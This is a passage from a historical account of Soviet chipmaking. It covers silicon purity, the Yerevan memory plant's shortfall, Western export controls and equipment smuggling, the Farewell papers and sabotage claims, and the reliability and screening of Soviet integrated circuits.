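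The younger Alexander Shokin blamed the work habits of Soviet staff as well as the buildings. He told the Computer History Museum that he titled his biography of his father *The Minister of Incredible Industry* partly because of the staff's poor technological discipline. (The interpreter's English version omits this remark.) He said the industry did not suit the country in many ways, but his father created it anyway. This is one insider's judgement, and it fits the bonus-driven changes at Mikron in 1975. It does not show how often people broke clean-room rules or how many chips were ruined as a result.

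### Why germanium lasted

Chipmaking needs pure silicon as well as clean rooms. Heating quartz with carbon gives silicon that is 98 or 99 per cent pure. Refiners turn this into trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C, and distil it repeatedly to remove impurities. They then pass its vapour with hydrogen over hot rods, where pure silicon builds up as a mass of small crystals called polysilicon.

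According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chipmakers' lobby, polysilicon for chips must now be at least 99.999999999 per cent pure, or "eleven nines". Solar panels need between six and ten nines. Chips need purer silicon because of doping, the deliberate addition of small amounts of other elements. A cubic centimetre of silicon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, and a lightly doped region may contain only 10¹⁵ dopant atoms in the same volume. Silicon with six nines contains up to 5 × 10¹⁶ foreign atoms per cubic centimetre, fifty times the number of intended dopant atoms. Most of them may be harmless, but if a tenth are boron, which is also a dopant, the factory cannot control the doping. With eleven nines the limit is 5 × 10¹¹. Chips of the 1960s could tolerate somewhat less pure silicon than today's, but six nines with a random mix of impurities would still have been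 far too impure.

The crystal grower melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400 °C, dips in a small seed crystal and slowly pulls it upwards as it turns. Silicon freezes onto the seed in one continuous crystal. Freezing also purifies the silicon, because most impurities mostly stay in the liquid. The concentration of iron in the first silicon to freeze is only about a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt. For phosphorus the fraction is about a third, and for boron about four-fifths, so refiners have to remove those two by distillation beforehand.

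The crystal's atoms must also be in the right places. A row of atoms that ends inside the crystal leaves a fault called a dislocation, and dopants can diffuse faster along it than through the surrounding silicon. Phosphorus that diffuses along a dislocation can pierce a transistor's thin base, as it did along the etched pits at Mikron.

Germanium is easier to work with than silicon. It melts at 938 °C, hundreds of degrees lower, and reacts much less with its container. Early transistor makers everywhere used it for that reason, despite two serious drawbacks. Germanium devices leak current when hot, and germanium's oxide dissolves in water, so it can't protect a planar circuit as silicon dioxide does.

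Soviet plants used germanium longer than American ones did, and Tsvetov told the Computer History Museum that this was because Soviet silicon was bad. The country had no specialised plants to grow good crystals. Svetlana's engineers knew that German ingots were excellent but could not buy them, and the Soviet ingots they received had dislocations and other faults. Tsvetov said that the transistor makers were ready to use silicon before the silicon makers, who belonged to other ministries, were ready to supply it. His account may be biased because he made transistors, but a 1962 Soviet article quoted by Lukanov supports it. In the article, the engineer Vladlen Dikovsky found that a transistor base about 1 micrometre wide would require more uniform silicon, better surface preparation and closer control of furnace temperature.

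Soviet industry kept its preference for germanium even as it adopted the new technology. *Semiconductor Producing Industry in the USSR* (Fedorov, 1979), a US Air Force translation of an article first published in 1977, reports that Soviet industry first used photolithography in mass production on germanium transistors. Its first production planar transistor was also germanium. Engineers could avoid relying on germanium's soluble oxide by depositing silicon dioxide on the germanium, but this added a step and produced a poorer join between the two materials.

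Trade figures suggest that Western controls pushed in the same direction. The CIA's *Soviet Imports of Polycrystalline Germanium* (1962) shows that the Soviet Union bought none from the reporting CoCom countries in 1959 or 1960, then 4,420 kilograms in 1961 and 5,000 in the first three quarters of 1962. Silicon got closer attention. COCOM's *Record of Discussion on Proposed German Export to Poland of Silicon* (1960) shows that delegates of nine CoCom governments met in March 1960 over a proposed West German sale to Poland, even though the silicon was for rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current, rather than for transistors. This makes Tsvetov's complaint more credible, though a case about Poland doesn't prove that the committee would have refused Svetlana its ingots.

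Soviet industry had some silicon in the 1950s. Yury Nosov told the Computer History Museum that his bureau began developing silicon diodes for computers in 1955. These were simple parts, made by melting a little aluminium into the silicon, and they had no thin base for a dislocation to pierce. Nosov thought that Soviet military diodes and transistors made before 1965 matched or surpassed American ones in quality, thanks to strict quality control. Such control can mean discarding most of a plant's output, so a plant can supply good diodes even if its silicon is poor. Nosov remembered almost no production in 1959 and about 40 large factories making diodes and transistors by 1965, which still could not meet demand. A crystal supply that had served a few laboratories would not be enough for production on that scale.

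### Chemicals from other people's factories

The electronics ministry's materials institute in Zelenograd supplied the industry with pure chemicals and with wafers that had an extra layer of silicon grown on them. Pulsar's engineers, then copying the SN-51, had been getting very poor results diffusing phosphorus from a foreign solid compound by a foreign method. Lukanov quotes a surviving draft of a letter to a deputy minister, which records that samples of ultra-pure phosphorus trichloride arrived from Zelenograd in January 1964 and gave the best results so far. The letter is better evidence than a recollection, but Pulsar changed the method along with the chemical, so purity may not be the whole explanation.

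Such chemicals were hard to contain. In Lukanov's next laboratory, at the institute behind Mikron, engineers built a device to inject measured doses of boron tribromide into a furnace. At night the vapour seeped through tiny cracks and reacted with moisture in the air. The engineers covered the device with thin rubber, but it turned to yellow dust. Four layers did no better, and pharmacies in Zelenograd refused to sell them rubber goods in bulk. The same group obtained purer nitrogen by letting it boil off from the liquid instead of taking it as a gas, which left most of the moisture and oil behind. Lukanov believed that they were the first in the industry to do this, in 1966 or 1967.

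These laboratories used chemicals by the bottle, but a factory needs the same purity in every delivery for years. A bad batch of photoresist or acid looks just like a good one until the dies fail. Tsvetov said that special institutes developed the materials, but there was never enough. Even getting ordinary materials could require a personal visit. Early in his career, he travelled to Elektrostal, a steel town near Moscow, to get a couple of sheets of heat-resistant steel for furnaces.

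The division of the economy into ministries made this worse. The younger Shokin gave the Computer History Museum the example of a laser crystal, which grows from a melt much as silicon does. The chemical ministry had to supply the crystals to the defence ministry, but only the electronics ministry built the machines for growing them, and it had built those for its own use. When the chemical ministry demanded machines, the electronics ministry refused, according to the English interpretation, but in the Russian Shokin says that it delivered them. In either version, three ministries had to agree before the crystals could be supplied.

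The chip industry was, and still is, a small customer for bulk chemical makers. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected chips to use 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon in 2025, or 2.4 per cent of the total, and solar panels to use nearly all the rest. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, adds that a polysilicon plant has to make both solar and chip grades to stay in business. A Western supplier can charge chipmakers more for purity, but a Soviet chemical plant with a quota in tonnes would have gained very little from distilling a small batch five more times. This is an inference from how quotas worked, since nobody has published purity records for Soviet photoresist, acids or gases that could be compared with Western ones.

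### The Yerevan memory plant

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a ready-to-run factory from a Japanese firm for Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia. The factory made plated-wire memory, a computer memory that competed with chips. To make it, workers electroplate fine wires with a thin magnetic film, lay them side by side, and run a second set of wires across them. Each crossing stores one bit in the direction of the film's magnetisation.

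The CIA estimated that such memory cost about a dollar a bit, when most other kinds cost pennies or less. Armed forces bought it anyway, because it keeps its data without power and withstands radiation and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. American engineers had developed it for the guidance computers of the Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

The Japanese handed over the factory in December 1976. The contract included extensive documentation, which the CIA thought was enough for the Soviets to build duplicate plants. The factory's rated output was 120 million bits a year, more than any of the firm's plants in Japan, because the Soviet side had insisted on a high figure. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 per cent of the 180 million it would have made at its rated speed. Even a plant that climbed steadily from nothing to full output over those 18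 months would have made 90 million.

The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet base metals, not to the Japanese equipment. This is physically plausible, because the film is so thin that a scratch or a speck of foreign metal in the wire underneath disturbs it, and impurities in the plating bath change its magnetic properties. "Base metals" could refer to either the wire or the metals in the bath.

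The declassified text doesn't identify who made the diagnosis. A Japanese engineer would have preferred to blame the metal rather than the machines, and so would an Armenian manager whose metal came from another ministry. The rating is doubtful, since no plant of the kind had ever reached it. The Japanese firm also gave up plated-wire memory the year it handed over the factory, so Yerevan soon had no working sister plant to ask for help. New staff, weak management or a lack of orders could also have held output down. Trying a few reels of Japanese wire with the same people and machines would have settled the question, because a jump in output would have shown that the metal was at fault. No published source reports such a trial.

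The Yerevan plant had the original maker's machines and documents, which the SN-51 team at Pulsar lacked, yet it produced almost nothing for a year and a half. The contract covered everything inside the factory, but the metal came from outside, as silicon, acids and gases did for a chip plant. A foreign builder could do little about that short of supplying the metal as well. Yerevan did not make chips and used no silicon, lithography or diffusion furnaces, so its figures can't substitute for the missing Soviet chip yields.

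## Production equipment, bought, smuggled and home-made

The Yerevan plant got its machines from a single supplier, along with documents for running them as a factory, whereas Soviet chip plants used a mix of machines built by Soviet works, sold openly by foreign firms and smuggled in through third countries. The US government claimed in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) that the foreign machines had more than halved the Western lead in microelectronics. But the machines could help a factory only if it could install them, keep them accurate and supply them with the right materials.

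### What has to come with a machine

| Machine | Job | What else the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern generator and photorepeater | Make the masks | Very flat glass plates, layout data in the right format, a microscope for inspecting masks |
| Aligner or stepper | Prints a mask's pattern on the wafer | Lamps, photoresist suited to their light, spare optics |
| Diffusion furnace | Grows oxide and drives in dopants | Quartz tubes, temperature sensors, pure gases |
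| Ion implanter | Fires dopant atoms into the silicon | Vacuum pumps and seals, a way to check the dose |
| Tester | Checks each circuit electrically | Fine probes, a test program for each product, chips known to be good |

A pattern generator draws an enlarged image of one layer of a single die on a glass plate. A photorepeater shrinks this image and prints it in rows to make a mask with a copy for every die on the wafer. An aligner positions the mask over the wafer and exposes the whole wafer at once. A stepper, which American plants began to adopt around the end of the 1970s, projects a reduced image of one or a few dies onto the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats.

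Installing an American machine in a Soviet plant can change how it behaves. American machines run on alternating current at 60 cycles per second, and the Soviet grid supplied 50. An ordinary pump motor built for the American grid turns about a sixth more slowly on the Soviet one, so the vacuum or gas flow may not match the manual.

Next, the plant has to calibrate the machine. An ion implanter's dose N, in atoms per square centimetre, follows from the beam current I, the time t, the charge q on each ion and the area A that the beam sweeps:

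N = It/(qA)

Chipmakers use a light dose of boron to raise the switching voltage of some MOS transistors. By the arithmetic used earlier for sodium, 3 × 10¹¹ boron atoms per square centimetre just below an oxide 100 nanometres thick raise it by about 1.4 volts. If the current meter reads 10 per cent low, the wafers get 11 per cent too much boron and the switching voltage is 0.15 volts too high. Customers of the machine's maker can ask for a service engineer with a reference instrument. Anyone else has to find the error by running test wafers, and may suspect the furnace first.

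Spare parts matter even more for output. Suppose a machine runs for 500 hours between breakdowns. If an engineer can repair it in 10 hours with a part from stock, it works 98 per cent of the time. If the plant has to wait 60 days for a smuggler to deliver the part, the machine works 26 per cent of the time, and the plant needs nearly four machines to match the output of one with parts in stock.

Soviet industry was bad at this kind of support even for its own products. The CIA listed poor installation support and delayed maintenance among the reasons Soviet computers did less work than they could, and thought similar problems lay behind the lag in microelectronics and test equipment.

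### Machines from Minsk and Moscow

Tsvetov, the Svetlana engineer, told the Computer History Museum that a leading institute set the requirements for each of the ministry's home-made machines, and a specialised institute or factory designed and built it. The leading institute received the first machines, and other plants got theirs later. There were never enough, and the ministry decided who got them, so Tsvetov had to go there and ask.

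He thought highly of the best machines. He rated a Moscow institute's set of ion implanters, designed for different voltages and doses, very close to the foreign level. His other example was the underground workshop in Minsk, where the builders had set the equipment on stone because it expands less than metal when it warms. He named only the city, so the workshop's link to Planar is an inference. Granite, the usual choice, expands by about 7 micrometres per metre for each degree, and steel by about 12. The workshop's temperature could vary by one degree, which changes a length of 76 millimetres, the width of a wafer, by about 0.5 micrometres in granite and 0.9 in steel.

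Tsvetov said that the resulting machines could compete with Japanese and American ones, but it isn't certain which machines he meant. The transcript has both "steppers" and a garbled phrase that is probably "step-and-repeat", a term engineers used for both photorepeaters and wafer steppers. A country could build an excellent photorepeater and still be far from a good production stepper, because a photorepeater can take hours over one mask, which then prints many wafers, while a stepper has to align and expose every wafer quickly, all day, for years.

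His judgement also rests on a visit to where the machines were made, and he didn't describe how they performed in a chip plant or how many Planar could deliver. According to American evidence, Soviet buyers kept looking for pattern generators, photorepeaters and aligners abroad, which suggests that Planar's machines were too few, too poor, or both.

Planar now seems stronger in mask equipment than in machines that print wafers. According to heise online's *Chip production*, Russian chipmakers such as Angstrem depended on foreign lithography machines until a Zelenograd centre and Planar produced the first Russian one. It prints lines 350 nanometres wide, which was normal in the 1990s. In January 2026 Planar opened a centre for mask-making equipment at the 90-nanometre level. It is the only such centre in the former Soviet Union, according to *Lukashenko launches unique microelectronics production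 facility in Minsk* (2026) by BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency. This difference would fit the narrower reading of Tsvetov's praise, but it is weak evidence about the machines he saw in the early 1980s, because the Soviet electronics industry collapsed in between.

### What the West would sell

CoCom was founded in 1949 without a treaty. By the early 1980s its members were Japan and fourteen NATO countries. The members agreed on lists of goods, and each then granted or refused export licences under its own law. A government that wanted to make an exception for a sensitive item had to submit the case to the others, any of which could object.

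In *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), Thane Gustafson, a political scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes how the United States applied its own export controls. The Commerce Department kept a list of goods with possible military uses and consulted the Defense Department about them. For each sale, officials judged how likely the buyer was to divert the product to a military use. This worked badly for chipmaking, since the same furnace can process chips for a calculator or a missile.

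Much of what a chip plant needed was never on the export control lists, or was on them only for a time. Before 1980 Soviet buyers legally bought hundreds of tonnes of electronics-grade silicon, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. Controls had evidently loosened since 1960, when CoCom delegates worried about silicon for Polish rectifiers. The United States restricted silicon again around 1980, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet buyers continued to get it through smugglers.

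Other goods came from countries outside CoCom. The Minsk workshop used Swiss instruments, which Tsvetov said were for making semiconductor equipment and were not such equipment themselves. An embargo on steppers does little to stop such a purchase. The United States had limited influence over this trade because it sold so little. In 1979 its high-technology exports to the Soviet Union were $183 million, about a tenth of the combined sales of West Germany, France and Japan, according to Gustafson.

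Buying equipment legally could greatly reduce a factory's scrap. A CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) gives the example of American machines for grinding the small, precise ball bearings required in missile guidance systems. The CIA thought Soviet machines could probably have produced good enough bearings, but only slowly and with an abnormally high rejection rate. A few imported machines would have been enough to supply bearings to every Soviet missile designer.

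A missile programme needs a limited number of bearings, which a few machines can make. Chip production needed more machines, because an electronics ministry has to equip whole plants for every stage from growing the crystal to the final test.

### Front companies and hired diverters

In 1982 the CIA reported that the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of chipmaking equipment, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in just over ten years. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense raised the count to more than 2,500 major machines acquired between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. This total includes machines that anyone could export freely, so it overstates the number smuggled. The same office gave examples of illegal purchases from two successive years in the early 1970s.

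| Machine | First year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion furnaces | 99 | 64 |
| Crystal pullers | 30 | 24 |
| Mask aligners | 10 | none listed |
| Photorepeaters | none listed | 3 |
| Pattern generators | none listed | 3 |
| Reactors for growing an extra layer of silicon | none listed | 3 |
| Chip testers | 3 | 1 |

Furnaces make up 163 of the 240 machines. Ten aligners could hardly have kept 99 new furnaces busy across several plants, even though a plant needs many furnaces because wafers spend hours in them. Either the lists leave out many aligners, or the furnaces went into lines where Soviet machines did the printing. In the second case, the overlay of the finished chips still depended largely on Planar.

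Soviet trade officials, many of them intelligence officers, often hired Western businessmen to do the smuggling. These diverters worked for a fee or a percentage of the price. They usually agreed on the contract in Moscow, then set up front companies, bought the machines under a false description or for a false customer, and shipped them through several countries. American officials identified more than 300 participating firms in over 30 countries.

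Richard Mueller, a West German, had more than 75 such firms at one time. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he tried to send seven large VAX computers, which engineers used to design chips, through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment.

Werner Bruchhausen, another West German, ran a similar network in the late 1970s. His companies in California bought chipmaking equipment from American manufacturers and sent it to the Soviet Union through West Germany. American courts later convicted him and two associates. American manufacturers had little reason to suspect an order from a Californian firm, which gave the network an advantage over a Soviet trade office.

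Because of that deception, the manufacturer did not know the plant had its equipment and could not send a service engineer. Diverters sometimes provided this service instead. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, they could arrange for professionals to set up, test and service the equipment. This help depended on the diverter staying in business and out of prison. Soviet inspectors stationed at Western firms, officially to check goods before delivery, also collected production data.

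Smugglers also brought in finished chips, perhaps as many as 100 million a year for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. If that estimate is roughly right, they brought in more than twice as many chips each year as the CIA's figure for Soviet output of single-piece circuits in 1972. Smuggling on that scale suggests that the region's own industry could not supply enough good chips.

### Whether the machines narrowed the Western lead

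The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in 1985. It held the imported equipment "largely responsible" for the Soviet advance. In 1982, the CIA had judged that the Soviet Union could not have reached its level in microelectronics without Western technology.

The 1985 figure agrees with the CIA's separate estimate for microprocessors, but the 1975 figure of at least ten years is harder to believe. By the CIA's own dates, the microprocessor copies of 1977 and 1978 were only three to five years behind their originals, so Soviet industry would have had to make up half the lag in about three years. The two figures more likely measure different things. The 1975 estimate may be based on what ordinary plants were making, which would give a long lag, and the 1985 estimate on when new chips first appeared,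 which would give a short one.

American estimates of the Soviet lag had also changed abruptly before. By Malashevich's account, they fell by about six years between 1976 and 1979, which is faster than any set of factories improves.

The boldest claim in the CIA's 1982 report was its calculation that the equipment and know-how, "if combined", could meet all Soviet military needs for high-quality microelectronics, or half of all Soviet needs. This figure assumes that the machines stood in complete lines and ran properly. Actual production could fall far short of such a figure, as the Yerevan plant showed.

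The Zelenograd veterans, who thought the smuggled supply was too small for production, had reason to understate foreign help, while American officials who wanted stricter export controls had reason to exaggerate it. The figure of 2,500 machines over a decade works out to about 250 a year for an entire ministry. That could transform a few favoured plants while most engineers never saw a foreign machine.

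Even so, foreign machines very likely had some effect on the lag. A better aligner reduces overlay error as soon as it is used properly, and a plant with two extra furnaces can process more wafers without its staff learning anything new. The size of the effect is unknown because the Americans counted the machines bought, not the good chips made. Measuring it would require the yield and output of the same plant before and after a foreign machine arrived, and nobody has published such figures.

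### What Soviet industry did with imports

Gustafson asked whether an industry receiving foreign technology could put it to work, spread it beyond a few showcase plants and then develop it further. Some Western experts he cited estimated that each rouble spent on imported equipment required about five more for training and supporting facilities. By that estimate, an import programme could tie up resources that other plants needed.

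Gustafson's main example of failure was the chemical industry. By the end of the 1970s, Western equipment produced between two-thirds and all of the Soviet output of several plastics and synthetic fibres. Output had risen quickly, but after twenty years of imports the industry still couldn't advance on its own. In 1974, Soviet and East German engineers completed a plant for making polyethylene at high pressure, and it won a State Prize in 1976. By the time Gustafson wrote, Western firms were developing a more productive low-pressure process.

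Soviet truck makers did much better. They hired an American company, Pullman-Swindell, to design three foundries for the huge Kama truck plant, and kept a rotating team of 70 Soviet engineers in the United States to oversee the work. They designed a fourth themselves. Gustafson argued that they learned a lot because they were already skilled at making trucks and insisted on thorough training. George Holliday took a less favourable view of the motor industry in a 1978 dissertation that Gustafson cites, concluding that the Soviet Union kept importing because it was fundamentally unable to keep up with Western developments.

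None of these cases involves a chip plant, and Gustafson's argument gives reasons to expect either success or waste there. He found that skilled, high-priority industries absorbed foreign technology best, and he supported export controls for those industries. Soviet microelectronics had high priority and capable physicists, but it also had many of the weaknesses he blamed for poor results elsewhere, such as bonuses tied to current output, which made managers reluctant to stop a line and refit it.

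The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes one case in which Soviet engineers successfully absorbed technology close to chipmaking. The Ministry of Foreign Trade obtained a complete set of machines for making printed circuit boards, on which chips are mounted, and the engineers copied it for 11 production lines. But circuit boards have far coarser patterns than chips and need no furnaces or doping. Having the complete set also let the engineers see how each machine fitted with the next.

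Gustafson and the Pentagon could both be right. Imported furnaces can raise a plant's output within a year even if its engineers never learn to build a better furnace. The plant then needs another import when the next generation of chips arrives, and by then Western plants have moved on too. At Kama, Soviet engineers avoided this dependence by working beside the designers for long periods, which was impossible with smuggled equipment.

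### The Farewell papers and the sabotage claim

Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB's technology-collection branch, showed Western governments what Soviet industry was asking Soviet spies to find. In 1981 and early 1982 he passed thousands of documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about the documents in July 1981. The Pentagon's 1985 account does not name Vetrov, but historians generally trace much of its information on Soviet collection to the documents he passed.

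Designers in 12 industries sent requests for foreign documents or hardware to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian). The commission listed the requests, set aside money and divided the work among the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met about a third of them.

According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the electronics industry received over 6,000 pieces of Western equipment through this programme between 1976 and 1980, more than any other industry. Yet it ranked only fourth in the research costs Soviet officials thought they had saved. This could mean that electronics plants found their imports harder to use, but the comparison is rough because Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings and the figures cover research, not production.

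One request was for a memory-chip tester made by Fairchild's subsidiary Xincom. The electronics ministry wanted a sample to copy and to buy the model in volume for its production lines. The collectors obtained one, and the Pentagon estimated that copying its design saved several hundred man-years of work. In 1974 the CIA described the Soviet industry's own testers as giving only a pass or fail. A good tester would have been valuable because it could show engineers which memory cells failed and under what conditions, which would help them start looking for the cause.

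Most requests for "technology" were for hardware alone, so Soviet ministries were asking mainly for things a collector could carry away, while an American panel under J. Fred Bucy was advising Washington to worry more about know-how. The request lists may understate Soviet interest in training, since a ministry would arrange a long stay at a foreign factory through a trade contract rather than the KGB.

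The Farewell papers also led to claims of sabotage. Gus Weiss, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, wrote in a CIA journal in 1996 that American agencies used the Soviet lists to plant faulty goods. He said that doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and that defective plans disrupted factories. Thomas Reed, a former colleague on the council staff, claimed in a 2004 memoir that sabotaged software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982.

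Weiss was in a position to know about such a programme, and the idea was practical, since American officials who knew what the collectors wanted could arrange for them to get an altered version. But his account and Reed's are recollections by men who were proud of the operation. No doctored chip or machine has come to light, nor has any Soviet plant record of the damage. A former KGB officer from the region denied that the pipeline explosion happened as Reed described it. It is reasonable to believe that the CIA planted some faulty goods, but there is no good evidence that they did much harm.

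Chipmaking machines would have been a poor choice for sabotage. A furnace that ruins wafers shows the fault in its first batches, and Soviet engineers were used to repairing machines without the maker's help. A sabotaged chip that passes its test and fails a year later is much harder to detect. Fear of such chips might have done more harm than the chips themselves, if it led Soviet plants to retest or reject good imports.

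Sabotage can't explain the earlier production troubles. Vetrov began passing documents six years after the yield collapsed at Mikron.

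## Reliability after the factory test

Ordinary manufacturing faults also produce chips that pass their test and fail months later. The test checks whether a chip works on that day, at that temperature and voltage, without measuring how much oxide is left at the bottom of a pit or how firmly a wire is attached.

### How a working chip fails

An oxide layer 100 nanometres thick with 12 volts across it carries an electric field of 1.2 million volts per centimetre, well below the roughly 10 million that good silicon dioxide withstands. At the bottom of a pit where only 15 nanometres of oxide remain, the field is 8 million volts per centimetre. The chip passes its test, but a small current leaks through the thin spot, damages the oxide further, and eventually burns a short circuit through it.

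Aluminium tracks also wear out, because moving electrons push the aluminium atoms along them. Where a track climbs over a step in the oxide, it may thin to a fifth of its normal thickness, which makes the same current five times as dense. A track's life is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the current density, so the thin point lasts about a twenty-fifth as long as the rest.

A bond wire can touch its pad well enough to carry current without a proper weld, then come loose as the chip warms and cools. If the glass around a pin cracks, moist air enters the package, and the water condenses and corrodes the aluminium. In MOS chips, sodium left in the oxide slowly shifts the switching voltage. American chips had such faults too. Texas Instruments' *Failure Mechanisms of Monolithic Microcircuits* is a full volume on them, written as part of a handbook for NASA.

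### Why low yield and early failure go together

A process that makes holes in the oxide also makes pits that go almost all the way through it. The factory test removes the dies with holes, but dies with only pits pass and go to customers.

If a plant produces one hidden flaw for every 50 fatal ones, all scattered at random, the Poisson yield formula gives the share of passing dies with no hidden flaw as the yield to the power 1/50. At a plant with a 50 per cent yield, 1.4 per cent of passing dies have a hidden flaw. At a plant with a 10 per cent yield, 4.5 per cent do. The lower-yield plant delivers fewer chips, and its chips are more than three times as likely to have a hidden flaw.

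Yield and reliability don't always rise and fall together. A badly aligned mask may ruin some dies and leave the others sound, and a plant that tightens its test limits lowers its yield while improving the chips it sells. The few Soviet yield figures therefore can't be converted into failure rates.

### Ten thousand chips in one machine

A few weak chips in a hundred matter little to someone with a pocket calculator, but a large computer has thousands of chips and may stop when any one of them fails. If N chips each fail at an average rate of λ per hour, the average time between failures is

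1/(Nλ)

If each chip fails once per million hours, or once in 114 years, a machine with 10,000 chips fails on average every 100 hours. If each chip fails once per ten million hours, the machine fails every 1,000 hours. A 24-hour calculation has a 79 per cent chance of finishing without a failure at the higher failure rate and a 98 per cent chance at the lower one.

Factories can remove many weak chips by burn-in, which means running chips hot for some days and discarding those that fail. Heat speeds up a fault by the factor

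F = exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the chip's absolute temperatures in normal use and in the oven, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an energy that depends on the fault. For a chip that normally runs at 55 °C and an oven at 125 °C, F is about 78 when E is 0.7 electronvolts, so a week in the oven advances such a fault as much as a year and a half of normal use. Heat speeds up the failure of weak oxide less. With a typical E of 0.3 electronvolts, F is only 6.5, so the plant also has to raise the voltage to find the thin spots quickly.

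The table shows what a week of burn-in would do for a computer with 10,000 chips, of which 200 are weak and last 1,000 hours on average. The others fail once per ten million hours.

| Burn-in at 125 °C | Weak chips left | Hours between failures in a new machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 5 |
| One week, if the fault is weak oxide | 67 | 15 |
| One week, if F is 78 | 0 | 1,000 |

If a factory skips burn-in, weak chips fail in its customers' machines, which keep stopping until those chips have been replaced. But burn-in takes time, ovens and power. A plant that makes 100,000 chips a month and burns in each for a week needs about 23,000 oven sockets, and a manager whose bonus depends on this month's deliveries has little reason to ask for them.

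### What Soviet plants threw out

Soviet plants had compulsory screening tests, according to a 1979 Soviet textbook translated in *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology* (1981), a publication of the US government translation service JPRS. Inspectors examined the dies and bonds under magnification. The plant heated the finished chips, moved them between hot and cold, and spun them in a centrifuge at up to 20,000 times the force of gravity. At that acceleration, a 7-milligram die pulls on its mounting with the force of a 140-gram weight. Leak tests and electrical tests followed.

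Only chips that had to meet higher reliability requirements also went through a long electrical run at high temperature. According to the textbook, this run is very effective at exposing scratched or thin metal and pinholes in the oxide, which inspectors tend to miss.

The textbook gives typical figures for the share of chips that each test rejected.

| Test | Rejected (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Inspection of the finished package | 10.6 |
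| Leak tests | 8.9 |
| Electrical test at normal temperature | 7.4 |
| Inspection of the bonds | 5.0 |
| Electrical test in the cold | 4.7 |
| Inspection of the dies | 3.7 |
| Speed and timing test | 1.6 |
| Long electrical run at high temperature | 0.7 |
| Electrical test in the heat | 0.6 |

Together the tests rejected 43.2 per cent of the chips. American cost figures for memory chips in 1983 imply a loss of about 30 per cent after packaging, but the chips and tests differed too much for a close comparison. Missing welds, a fault of workmanship rather than physics, accounted for about a quarter of the rejects at bond inspection. The low reject rate in the hot run could mean that few weak chips were left by then, or that the run was too mild to find them.

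Computer factories could still damage a sound chip. The textbook warns that bending the pins by hand can crack the seal, that hot solder can loosen the die, and that static electricity can puncture the oxide. According to the textbook, failures most often happen because equipment designers use chips outside their limits, but computer builders tended to blame the chips.

### Stripped computers and replaced modules

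The CIA wrote in 1974 that it had ample evidence of poor quality and reliability in Soviet and East European integrated circuits. In its most striking example, three R-20 computers were stripped to complete a fourth. This doesn't show that three-quarters of all the chips were bad, because if only a quarter of one type of chip worked, the factory would need four machines' worth of that type to complete one computer, even if every other part was perfect. In a note to its production table, apparently about diodes and transistors, the agency added that rejects by customers were probably substantial.

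Soviet computers were unreliable even before they contained integrated circuits. *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), a CIA memorandum about transistor machines, reported that computers arrived with many defects because plant managers relaxed quality standards to meet output targets. It attributed most failures in service to equipment such as printers and tape drives. Frequent breakdowns are therefore weak evidence that a computer's chips were faulty.

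The Elbrus-2 supercomputer provides better evidence, because Wolcott gives figures for its separate units. In the official tests of 1985, a processor failed on average every 92 hours, an input-output processor every 565 hours and a main memory unit every 1,263 hours. The largest version had ten processors, so one would fail about every nine hours. A job that needed 24 hours on one processor had a 23 per cent chance of interruption, and one user called running jobs on the machine "nerve-wracking". An interrupted job restarted on another processor from its last saved point.

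Much of the trouble came from the processor's multi-die modules. At first, engineers reportedly replaced about five of these a day. Switching a processor on and off tended to break its chips, and by one estimate this alone added 12 to 18 months to the work of getting the machine running. In 1989 the makers replaced the modules with gate arrays, chips that carry a standard grid of logic gates and differ only in their wiring. The time between processor failures reportedly rose to 240–500 hours.

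This is close to a test of the components, because the design of the computer stayed much the same. But a gate array also replaces many soldered connections with wiring on the die, which would improve reliability even if the old dies had been sound. The first gate arrays had also failed, because the computer's cooling system removed too little heat and their ceramic frames cracked. The computer's designers were at least partly responsible for that fault.

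The designers had expected bad chips, so an Elbrus processor could repeat a failed instruction up to 16 times, and the system could automatically take a faulty unit out of service. Technicians needed about 36 minutes on average to repair a processor. At the nuclear weapons institute in the closed city of Arzamas-16, a skilled crew kept the machine running nearly all the time. At sites without such a crew, it was unlikely to run for long.

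### Military inspectors

The Soviet armed forces used their own inspectors to check quality rather than rely on the factories' assurances. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka*, trace this system of military acceptance to a 1930 statute that placed officers and engineers inside the plants. The inspectors answered only to the defence ministry and could watch production, read the factory's records, run trials and refuse a delivery. By 1940 there were more than 20,000 of them.

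Every factory also had its own quality department, but officials at all levels could gain by overlooking defects, because the plan measured output by quantity. The defence ministry had more reason to care about quality, since its soldiers would suffer if weapons were defective. Most of Harrison and Simonov's documents date from the 1930s, decades before the first Soviet chip, but they quote an official description from 1976 in which the inspectors have much the same powers.

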